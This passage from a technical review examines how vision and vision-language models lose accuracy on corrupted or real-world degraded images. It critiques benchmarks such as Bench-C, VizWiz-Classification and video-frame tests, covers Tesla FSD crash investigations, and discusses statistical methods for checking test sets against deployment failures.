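Dividing each model's loss by its accuracy above chance changes the rank correlation between loss and clean accuracy from 0.86 to about −0.45. Emu3-Chat loses the most, 40% of its advantage over guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL loses 28% and SAIL-VL-1.6 loses the least, at 19%. This correction is rough because it assumes four options per question, but it shows that the link between ability and fragility depends on how the loss is calculated.

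SAIL-VL-1.6 also stands out under the equal-fragility assumption, because it lost 6.3 points when its clean accuracy implies a loss of 9.2. It had only the sixth-smallest loss in raw points, but the five models that lost less all had clean accuracy below 47%.

Neither calculation changes the fact that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on damaged images, at 0.552. The models' accuracy rankings on clean and damaged images have a rank correlation of 0.98, and only three of the 78 pairs of models change order. Two of those changes occur because SAIL-VL-1.6 overtakes DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Phi-4-Multimodal on damaged images. Running the 849 questions on clean images alone would have produced nearly the same ranking with about one ninety-fifth of the computation.

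Small differences in loss are also unreliable. Falcon2-VLM ranks first with a loss of 4.0 points and Emu3-Chat second with 4.1, but this 0.1-point gap is too small to count even under the lowest estimate of the standard error. Given the average rates of change above, the standard error of a model's loss would be about 0.14 points if the answers to all 95 damaged versions of a question changed independently, and 1.4 points if they always changed together. The true value is somewhere in between, because the versions come from one image and their answers tend to change together.

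### Do stronger models lose more on other questions?

VLM-RobustBench allows a check on questions that nobody selected for changing answers. Saxena and colleagues express the loss from a corruption as a share of the model's visual gain, the accuracy that the clean image adds:

Relative corruption error = (loss of accuracy / visual gain) × 100%

At 100%, the corrupted image helps the model no more than having no image. On MMBench, the strongest "upsampling" removed an average of 66% of what the image contributed. This measure accounts for weak models having less to lose more directly than a correction for guessing does, because it uses each model's actual score without the image.

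A model's average loss in points is its average relative error multiplied by its visual gain. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B had the highest clean accuracy of the nine models (90.7%) and the smallest average loss, about 1.7 points. Gemma 3 had the lowest clean accuracy (85.3%) and lost about 2.8 points. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and loss was about −0.5, so models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less, the opposite of the pattern in Bench-C. The correlation was about 0.6 on the harder MMMU-Pro, where clean accuracy ranged from 31% to 42%.

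With nine models, either correlation could be chance, but both fit the simple explanation that models starting near the floor have less accuracy to lose. On MMBench, the clean scores are close together and well above the floor, so weaker models have almost as much to lose as stronger ones. On MMMU-Pro, as on Bench-C, the weakest models start nearer the floor. These results give little support to a general rule that more capable models are more fragile.

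Most of these results also come from newer models than Bench-C's 13, which all date from 2024 or 2025. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, and the version of their paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Neither version of the Bench-C paper reports results for these four models on the full benchmark, though both studies include Gemma 3. The revised Bench-C paper also tests GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus, but on only 100 questions each. A loss measured on so few questions can have a standard error of up to about 4 points, which is too large to place either model among the 13.

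The selected questions could also be less informative about newer models. The three selectors have about a billion parameters or a little more, so where their answers change as the image degrades, a much stronger model may answer correctly at every severity.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. The Robustness Alignment Score also uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options to measure uncertainty and calibration error. Uncertainty, S, is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum, so it is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. Calibration error, C, is the distance between the model's top probability and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong.

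Write ΔS and ΔC for the changes from the clean image to the damaged one. Then:

RAS = −ΔC − (overconfidence penalty) − (hesitation penalty)

The overconfidence penalty applies when the model's calibration error (C) rises while its uncertainty (S) falls, and the hesitation penalty applies when C falls while S rises. Each penalty is the size of the rise multiplied by the size of the fall.

Suppose two models give the same right answer to a clean question and the same wrong answer in fog, but with different confidence. The correct option comes first in each list:

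| | Probabilities | Result | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | right | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| First model, fog | 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | wrong | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Second model, fog | 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.40 |

For the first model, C rises by 0.50 and S falls by 0.17, so the score is −0.50 − 0.50 × 0.17, or about −0.58. For the second, C rises by 0.10 and S also rises, so there is no penalty and the score is −0.10. Both models lost one right answer, but the first is now confidently wrong, a useful distinction for a system that hands uncertain cases to a person.

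Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, give independent evidence that probabilities reveal damage that doesn't show in the answers. They asked seven open VLMs whether an object was in a picture, then blacked out the object's pixels. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers fell only from 96% to 90%. But the models' probability of "yes" relative to "no" fell, often without changing the answer.

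However, the RAS can count losing a right answer as an improvement. Suppose a model is right with a top probability of 0.40 on a clean image and wrong with the same top probability on the degraded one. Its calibration error falls from 0.60 to 0.40, so if its uncertainty doesn't change, the RAS is +0.20. A model that goes from wrong to right at the same confidence gets −0.20. This can happen whenever the top probability is below one half, which is common on hard questions with four options.

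The penalties can also push the average RAS below zero when nothing has got worse overall, so a slightly negative score doesn't prove that a model has deteriorated. If calibration error rises on some questions after mild damage and falls on others, the changes in C may cancel out, but the penalties don't because they can only lower the score. For example, under mild contrast changes, Molmo's accuracy rose slightly, its average uncertainty fell by 0.004 and its average calibration error fell by 0.006, but its average RAS was −0.004.

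The RAS ranks the 13 models in almost the same order as accuracy loss alone, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Sui and colleagues emphasise that Falcon2-VLM loses less accuracy than mPLUG-Owl3 but has a worse RAS. Only a few models change order like this, and the gaps are small on both measures.

The RAS also moved more than accuracy between neighbouring severities when both were standardised. The average movement was 0.52 to 0.59 for the RAS, depending on the model, and 0.30 to 0.44 for accuracy. This is unsurprising because probabilities shift a little with almost every change to an image, while most answers stay the same. The result doesn't show that the extra movement helps predict failures.

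The score is probably more useful for studying types of failure than for ranking models. Sui and colleagues calculated it separately for questions a model got right on the clean image and those it got wrong. Idefics3 had one of the worse scores on the first group and a consistently positive one on the second. They interpret this as instability rather than real recovery, which seems right, since a model that often changes its answers will lose some correct ones and reach others by chance. The revision also groups questions by how the answer changes as the image degrades, separating, for instance, lasting corrections from temporary ones, so the order of the answers, which κ leaves out, matters again.

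### When mild damage raises accuracy

Some models scored higher on slightly damaged images than on clean ones. Idefics3 rose from 56.1% to 56.8% on images with mild spatter, the effect of drops on a lens. Sui and colleagues found 28 such cases at severity 1. They connect these cases to the visual quality paradox, Xing and colleagues' earlier term for a model doing better on images that look worse to people.

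The gains are tiny, and none of them alone is evidence that damage helped. The largest was Falcon2-VLM's with mild brightening, where 40 wrong answers became right and 29 right answers became wrong. McNemar's test on these published counts gives (40 − 29)/√69, or about 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. The other 27 cases have even lower values.

Testing 13 models on 19 corruptions at severity 1 gives 247 combinations. If mild damage made no difference on average, accuracy would rise by chance in roughly half of them. It rose in only 28, about 11%, so even mild damage usually lowers accuracy.

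Sui and colleagues also conclude that the gains are illusory, but their reason is that the RAS was negative in all 28 cases, which they treat as a sign that the models' predictions had deteriorated. The counts of changed answers are a better argument, since the penalties alone can make the average negative. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, on questions selected because small models' answers changed.

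Mild damage could still have a real benefit. Sui and colleagues suggest that spatter may hide distracting textures, and it does appear more often than other corruptions among the 28. A researcher could test this by applying many random spatter patterns to the same images and checking whether the same questions improve each time.

### Questions that don't need the picture

Part of the motivation for Bench-C is that some questions can be answered from their wording alone, so damaging the image can't change much. In Saxena and colleagues' figures for MMBench, one of Bench-C's sources, subtracting each model's visual gain from its clean accuracy shows that the nine models got between 38% and 45% right with no image. Guessing among four options would give 25%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it could answer about a fifth to a quarter of the questions without the image.

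κ should remove many of these. If a selector can work out the answer from the text, it will probably give that answer at every severity, which contributes nothing to κ. But the filter covers only what the small selectors can work out. A larger model may know from general knowledge which chemical a question describes, while a selector with a billion parameters needs the diagram and wavers when it blurs. The question would enter Bench-C and then test the larger model's memory. Running the larger models on the 849 questions without images would identify such cases.

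A model can also use the picture without detecting the thing it is asked about. Lan and colleagues tested seven models on three benchmarks that are not among Bench-C's sources. All seven fell to near chance without the image but stayed accurate when it was heavily damaged. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, removing 75% of the pieces that a model divides the image into lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 by only about 3 points.

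Models can often guess the answer from the rest of the scene. A baseball field suggests a baseball glove even if the glove is blacked out. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that "yes" was always wrong, the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. An answer that stays the same under blur may come from the background, so a κ of 0 doesn't show that the models could still detect the relevant detail.

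Adding an explicit "unknown" option is one way to separate lost evidence from guessing, which κ lumps together. Lan and colleagues tried this with images mixed with heavy noise:

| Model | "Unknown", normal images | "Unknown", heavy noise | "Unknown", no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 3% | 0% |
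| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under noise, this separates the models far more sharply than any column of Bench-C's results. However, the last column shows that the two models that most often chose "unknown" for noisy images never chose it when there was no image, so the option doesn't reliably measure whether a model can detect that it lacks evidence. It would also favour models that choose "unknown" readily, unless the test counted unnecessary "unknown" answers on readable images as errors.

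## Failures in use: video, phones, photographs by blind people, clinics and roads

To estimate how often models fail in use, which Bench-C doesn't attempt, researchers need pictures from ordinary cameras and a record of what went wrong. They have tested models on neighbouring video frames, on one scene photographed with several phones, and on photographs that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. There are also records from an eye-disease screening system used in Thai clinics and from Tesla's driver assistance.

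### Neighbouring video frames

A video contains many nearly identical frames, so researchers can use it to check whether small changes in an image flip a model's answer. ImageNet-P simulates such changes, while Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues used changes between real video frames in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They picked one random frame from each video, the anchor, and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way.

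Four trained reviewers then compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor. They discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the label was wrong or they could see a significant change, such as motion or a difference in blur. This left 57,897 frames from 3,139 videos, in two sets named after their sources, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB.

No model's answers influenced the choice of frames, so the sets don't have the selector bias of ImageNet-A. But because the reviewers removed pairs with a clear change in blur, the sets measure stability under changes that people hardly notice, not how well a model performs when the camera shakes.

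A model gets credit for a video only if it is right on every neighbouring frame that the reviewers kept. These are some of the results on the ImageNet-Vid set. The first four rows are versions of the classifier ResNet-50:

| Model | Right on the anchor | Right on every similar frame | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| With added noise in training | 68.8% | 53.2% | 15.6 |
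| With extra training on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| With extra training on the worst video frames | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 |

Across all 47 classifiers, the median drop was 16 points on the ImageNet-Vid set and 10 on the Youtube-BB set. The small drop in the fourth row doesn't indicate a good model, because that version was wrong on most of the anchors.

The scoring rule is strict. A model with an independent 2% chance of error on each frame would make at least one error in 33% of 20-frame groups. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but a drop of 15 points still doesn't mean that 15% of frames are wrong. Shankar and colleagues say that an earlier study found a much smaller drop mainly because it used a less strict measure. The right measure depends on the use. A program that sorts holiday videos can average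 its answers over many frames, but averaging adds a delay that a car has less time for.

The cause of the flips is still unclear. One possible cause is video compression, which leaves small artefacts in some frames. If artefacts were the cause, training on simulated noise, blur or compression might help, but it didn't reduce the drop. On the Youtube-BB set, this training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the anchors from 57.0% to 62.3%, but accuracy under the strict rule only from 43.8% to 45.7%.

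Shankar and colleagues also removed, in turn, each of the three types of frame in a compressed video. Without one type, which reuses pixels from earlier frames, the drop for a ResNet-152 shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They conclude that compression isn't an important cause. However, removing frames also gives the model fewer chances to fail on each video, and it cut the number of videos from 1,109 to 415, so the comparison can't show how much compression contributes.

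Models that draw a box around each object had similar trouble. Their mean average precision, a standard detection score, fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points. It still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points when Shankar and colleagues ignored the object's name and scored only the box.

Accuracy under the strict rule rose roughly in line with accuracy on the anchors, so anchor accuracy alone predicts much of the ranking. The two sets could still help to check selection by simulated flips. A researcher could apply ImageNet-P's mild changes to each anchor and see whether a model flips on the same anchors as it does in the real video.

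### One scene, five phones

Two phones can produce different pictures of the same scene because their lenses, sensors and software differ. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this changes a model's answer. The researchers mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S10, in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed photographs of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed it from five angles. The same small classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the pictures.

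Cidon and colleagues called a photograph unstable if the model was right on at least one phone's picture and wrong on at least one other's. Their results form a response matrix with phones in the rows instead of models. Between 14% and 17% of the photographs were unstable, but most of the changes cancelled out in the averages, so the model's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%.

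A model's prediction sometimes changes even between photos from the same phone. The Galaxy took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the model labeled the first a bubble and the second a water bottle.

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time:

| What they varied | Accuracy | Unstable photographs |
|---|---|---|
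| JPEG quality (three levels) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Program that converts the raw sensor data | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | not given | 0.6% |

The third row compares two image-editing programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick. They stand in for the phones' own processing, which manufacturers don't fully open to outsiders. The accuracy gap and the share of unstable photographs imply that the model was right only on ImageMagick's version for about 9.5% of photographs and only on Photoshop's version for about 4.7%. The small effect in the last row came from differences in how phones decode JPEG files and disappeared with PNG files.

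These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some rows cover two versions of each photograph and others cover three or more, which gives the model more chances to change its answer.

Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences in image processing explain most of the instability, but another of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. They took raw files from the iPhone and the Galaxy and converted both with the same program, which should have removed most differences in processing and compression. Instability fell by only about 11.5% in relative terms, equivalent to going from 15% to roughly 13%. Cidon and colleagues suggest that the phones may have already processed the "raw" files. If they hadn't, much of the instability must come from the lenses, the sensors or random noise between shots.

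On most unstable photographs, the model had low confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong. A method that picks uncertain images, such as DeepGini, would probably find many of them. But on a noticeable group, the model was very confident with one phone's picture and not with another's. A developer who measured uncertainty only on the first phone's pictures would miss these.

The experiment used only one model, so it can't compare models. Extending the response matrix to several models and several phones would show whether stronger models succeed on every phone's picture of a scene while weaker ones succeed on only some.

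Such a test would also need held-out phones. Instability between the iPhone and the Galaxy was 7.2% after ordinary extra training on the Galaxy's pictures, but 4.2% when the extra training included ten iPhone pictures per category. A developer could therefore do well on a phone test by training for the phones in it, without making the model more stable on other phones.

### Photographs by blind people

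VizWiz-Classification uses 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what the pictures showed, whereas the earlier video frames and phone pictures came from researchers' collections and a laboratory. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet classifiers on it in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*.

They started with 39,189 photographs, each with five written captions, and kept those where at least two captions named one of their chosen ImageNet categories. Crowdworkers then marked which objects each photograph showed. The final set covers 200 categories, and about 36% of its photographs show more than one of them. A model's answer is right if it matches any category shown in the photograph.

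This procedure also selects images, but it relies on people instead of models. Several people must have recognised the object in each photograph, which avoids images where the object is invisible. This requirement also excludes the most badly damaged photographs, so the set probably understates how often a model would fail for blind users.

Crowdworkers had also marked flaws in most of the photographs. The table shows how far the models' accuracy on each kind of flaw fell below their accuracy on clean photographs, on average:

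| Flaw | Photographs | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Object partly hidden | 169 | 17.5 |

For all flawed photographs together, the gap was 10.3 points, and every model lost at least 6.7. The figures for dark, bright and hidden objects are less certain because they rest on few photographs. Bad framing was the most common flaw and rotation the third most common. Neither is among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so no method of selecting images from ImageNet-C can produce a set that tests for them.

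The true effect of the flaws may be larger, because the clean and flawed groups overlap. A photograph counted as clean if at least two of five crowdworkers marked it as free of flaws, and as flawed if at least two marked a flaw. Of the 7,147 photographs with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 count as both, which is about half of the clean group.

About three-quarters of the models' accuracy loss on flawed VizWiz photographs also occurs on clean ones. Compared with ImageNet, accuracy was 41.9 points lower on the flawed photographs and 31.6 points lower on those that count as clean, so image quality isn't the main reason for the low scores. Pictures taken at home differ from ImageNet's web photographs in many other ways, including clutter and unusual views. Even a perfect test of the effect of blur could therefore miss most of the failures that a blind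 user would meet.

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also compared 90 of the models on ImageNet-C and VizWiz. A model that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet-C tended to score only 5.6 points higher on the flawed VizWiz photographs. For blur alone, the gain was 4.2 points. They conclude that progress on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee similar progress on real photographs.

That is true of the size of the gains, but it doesn't show that ImageNet-C ranks models wrongly. If all 90 models lay exactly on a line where a 10-point gain became 5.6 points, both tests would rank them in the same order. A developer choosing between models needs to know how far the models scatter around that line.

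Some of that scatter is systematic. Models trained on larger datasets scored on average 4.6 points higher on the flawed photographs than the line predicts, while models trained for robustness scored 0.2 points lower. At the same ImageNet-C score, a model trained on more data would therefore do almost 5 points better on the real photographs, on average, than one trained for robustness. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the robustness methods fit simulated corruptions too closely.

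The photographs come from real use, but the blind people who took them never relied on these 100 classifiers. The results therefore show only what the models would have answered.

### Refused photographs in eye clinics

A deployed system can also fail by giving no answer. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that poor image quality obstructed the use of Google's eye-disease screening system in Thai clinics. Declining to grade an unreadable photograph is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result.

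Refusals make it harder to compare models. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 eye photographs. The first refuses to grade 200 and makes 16 errors on the other 800, an error rate of 2%. The second grades all 1,000 and makes 40 errors, or 4%. The first has half the error rate but grades fewer photographs correctly, 784 compared with 960. Which model is better depends on the harm from a wrong result and on how easily staff can take another photograph.

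A clinic's records can show that a system doesn't suit the photographs its staff can take. Finding out whether the model would have been wrong on the photographs the system rejected requires a specialist to grade those too. If the records omit rejections, a test set that predicts them well will seem to have no predictive value.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay ready to take over. It relies on cameras to see the road, and Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how FSD performs in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

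NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, citing four crashes. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA now suspects a narrower problem, that FSD's system for detecting poor camera visibility fails to detect it and warn the driver.

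NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one death, and six further incidents that investigators have yet to analyse. In the crashes they had reviewed, the system didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told investigators that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

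The investigation was still open in the autumn of 2026. NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on July 2, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), prompted by a crash on October 13, still describes the case as an engineering analysis. In these documents, NHTSA has raised concerns about a defect but has not concluded that one exists.

The crash reports are useful evidence about which scenes to test. A developer could reasonably add pictures of vehicles ahead in low sun or dust. But they are much weaker evidence about the vision model, because a crash happens only if the camera fails to get a clear picture or the model fails to find the vehicle, and the warning and the driver then also fail to prevent the collision. If a model misses a vehicle but the driver gets a warning ten seconds earlier and brakes, no crash is reported.

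Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles also wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate, because the calculation needs the distance driven with FSD on in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but an analyst would still have to work out how many of those miles were in fog or glare.

The crashes also can't be used to rank different companies' models, since they all involve Tesla's system. They could help to compare Tesla's software versions, and NHTSA has asked which version each car was running. But with nine crashes spread over several versions, only a very large difference would be detectable.

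### How to check a selected set against failures

A proper check needs images from use in which both failures and successes are known. The developers of ImageNet-A, the MAD competition and Bench-C tested models on their sets but did not follow those models into use. The procedure could work as follows:

1. Choose the test images and freeze them, along with the scoring rule, before looking at any failures. Draw a random set of the same size from the same pool for comparison.
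2. Run the exact versions of the models that people will use on both sets, including any steps that resize or compress the image.
3. Record failures during use, and save a random sample of all the images the models handle, including those they get right.
4. Have people label the cause of each failure without knowing which model made it. Causes might include blur, glare, bad framing, an ambiguous object or a fault outside the vision model.
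5. Test whether scores on the selected set predict the models' failure rates, and whether the selected images resemble the failed ones.

The random sample in step 3 is essential because failure logs are rarely complete. Suppose a model handles a million photographs and users report 500 errors. People check 2,000 random photographs and find 40 errors, a rate of 2% with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The model has probably made about 20,000 errors, so users reported about one in 40.

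For the first test in step 5, the selected set has to predict failures better than the random set does, and it should also predict them better than accuracy on clean images does.

The second test compares images by pairing each failure with a success from the same camera and similar conditions. An image encoder is then used to measure which of the two is closer to its nearest neighbour in the selected set. If the selection has nothing to do with failure, the failed image should be closer about half the time. If it is closer in 120 of 200 pairs, the same calculation as in McNemar's test gives (120 − 80)/√200, or about 2.8, which is good evidence that failures resemble the selected images more than successes do.

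The random set should go through the same calculation, because failed images may be more damaged than successful ones even in similar weather, which would make them closer to any collection of damaged images. The selected set passes only if it does clearly better than the random one. The encoder shouldn't be one of the selector models, because it might group images by its own weaknesses.

A set can pass one test and fail the other. Its images could closely resemble real failures but be too hard for the scores to rank the models. Its scores could also predict failure rates even though its images don't resemble real failures, because better models do better on almost any images.

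### Failures that nobody records

Incomplete records can make the ranking of models wrong if they miss a larger share of one model's failures than another's. If they missed the same share for every model, the failure rates would be too low but the ranking would still be correct. Suppose model A fails on 10% of foggy images and the log contains 30% of those failures. Its recorded failure rate is 3%. If model B fails on 5% and the log contains 90% of those failures, its recorded rate is 4.5%, so B looks worse than A even though it is better.

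This could easily happen if the software saves only images on which a model has low confidence. The log would then contain few of the model's confident errors. It would also favour test sets chosen by uncertainty or by unstable answers. Cidon and colleagues found that confidence is usually low on photographs that get unstable answers, so the selected images would resemble the logged ones simply because both were filtered in a similar way. Checking a random sample of all images avoids this circularity.

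The Tesla case has several gaps of this kind. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 seven months later, on June 27, 2024, so a validation study that ended in the spring of 2024 could have missed the most serious failure on the list.

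The worst crashes may be the hardest to record. Senator Markey's office, a critic of Tesla, argues that the company's automated reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system. This is plausible, and the same problem would affect any record that depends on the damaged device.

### When people take over

Drivers prevent many failures from becoming crashes, and this can reverse a comparison. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 trips through fog:

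| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a vehicle ahead | 40 | 20 |
| Driver takes over in time | 36 | 12 |
| Crash | 4 | 8 |

System Y's vision model misses half as many vehicles as System X's, but Y has twice as many crashes. Y's drivers may have become less attentive because the system usually works. A test set that correctly ranks Y's vision model above X's would seem to fail if the developer compared that ranking with the number of crashes.

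Counting takeovers instead doesn't solve the problem. Drivers also take over when the system has done nothing wrong, so the count depends partly on how cautious they are. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November in which Tesla claims that a new vision encoder improved the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times. The notes don't define a critical intervention or give the mileage behind the claim. According to the notes, the new version also makes driver monitoring less strict in some modes. If drivers pay less attention, they may intervene less often even when the vision model is no better.

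NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before it began, so a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. But some of these crashes may result from what the driver did after taking over, and a takeover that prevents a crash isn't recorded.

A better measure is how often the vision model failed to detect a vehicle ahead in time. People would mark the vehicles in video from a random sample of trips and from every takeover, then check them against the model's detections. X would then have 40 failures and Y 20, regardless of what the drivers did.

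### Why five models are too few

Even with perfect records, a comparison over a handful of models is weak evidence, although the rank correlation can sound convincing. If a selected image set ranks five deployed models in the same order as their failure rates, except for one swapped neighbouring pair, the rank correlation is 0.9.

Five models can appear in 120 different orders. One of these matches the failure ranking perfectly and four others have a single neighbouring pair swapped, so five orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. Another five give −0.9 or lower. If the test scores had nothing to do with the failures, a correlation this strong in either direction would still occur in 10 of 120 cases:

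p = 10/120 ≈ 0.08

This is above the usual 5% threshold. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal falls below it, with a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.02. With four models, even a perfect match gives 0.08. With ten, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to reach the threshold.

The five models that did best on VizWiz illustrate how unstable such small comparisons are:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on flawed VizWiz photographs |
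|---|---|---|
| ViT-large | 87.1% | 46.8% |
| VOLO | 87.0% | 51.8% |
| ViT-base | 86.0% | 44.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 46.9% |
| ResNeXt101-IG | 84.2% | 48.1% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, with a p-value of about 0.78. The table covers only five strong models, selected for their VizWiz results, and their ImageNet scores are similar. The correlation is therefore little evidence about the other 95 models, and it doesn't show that ImageNet accuracy is irrelevant to flawed photographs.

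The exact calculation also assumes that the failure ranking is correct. If two models have true failure rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, a developer needs to check about 22,000 images per model for the difference to be twice its standard error. Running both models on the same images reduces this to about 6,000 if the second model also fails on four-fifths of the images that the first gets wrong.

Saved images let developers compare many more models. A developer can run 50 candidates on the same random sample from one deployed system, even if people have used only one of them. This works well for labelling photographs but less well for driving, where a different model would have steered or braked differently, changing what the camera saw. Testing on saved images also misses what users do after an error, such as taking another picture.

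Researchers can already run a first version of this test with VizWiz-Classification. They could choose images from ImageNet-C with any of the selection methods, run the 100 classifiers on them, and measure how well the scores predict accuracy on the flawed VizWiz photographs. An equally large random sample of ImageNet-C images would provide the baseline. Many of the classifiers are variants of one another, but 100 results would still be far more informative than five.
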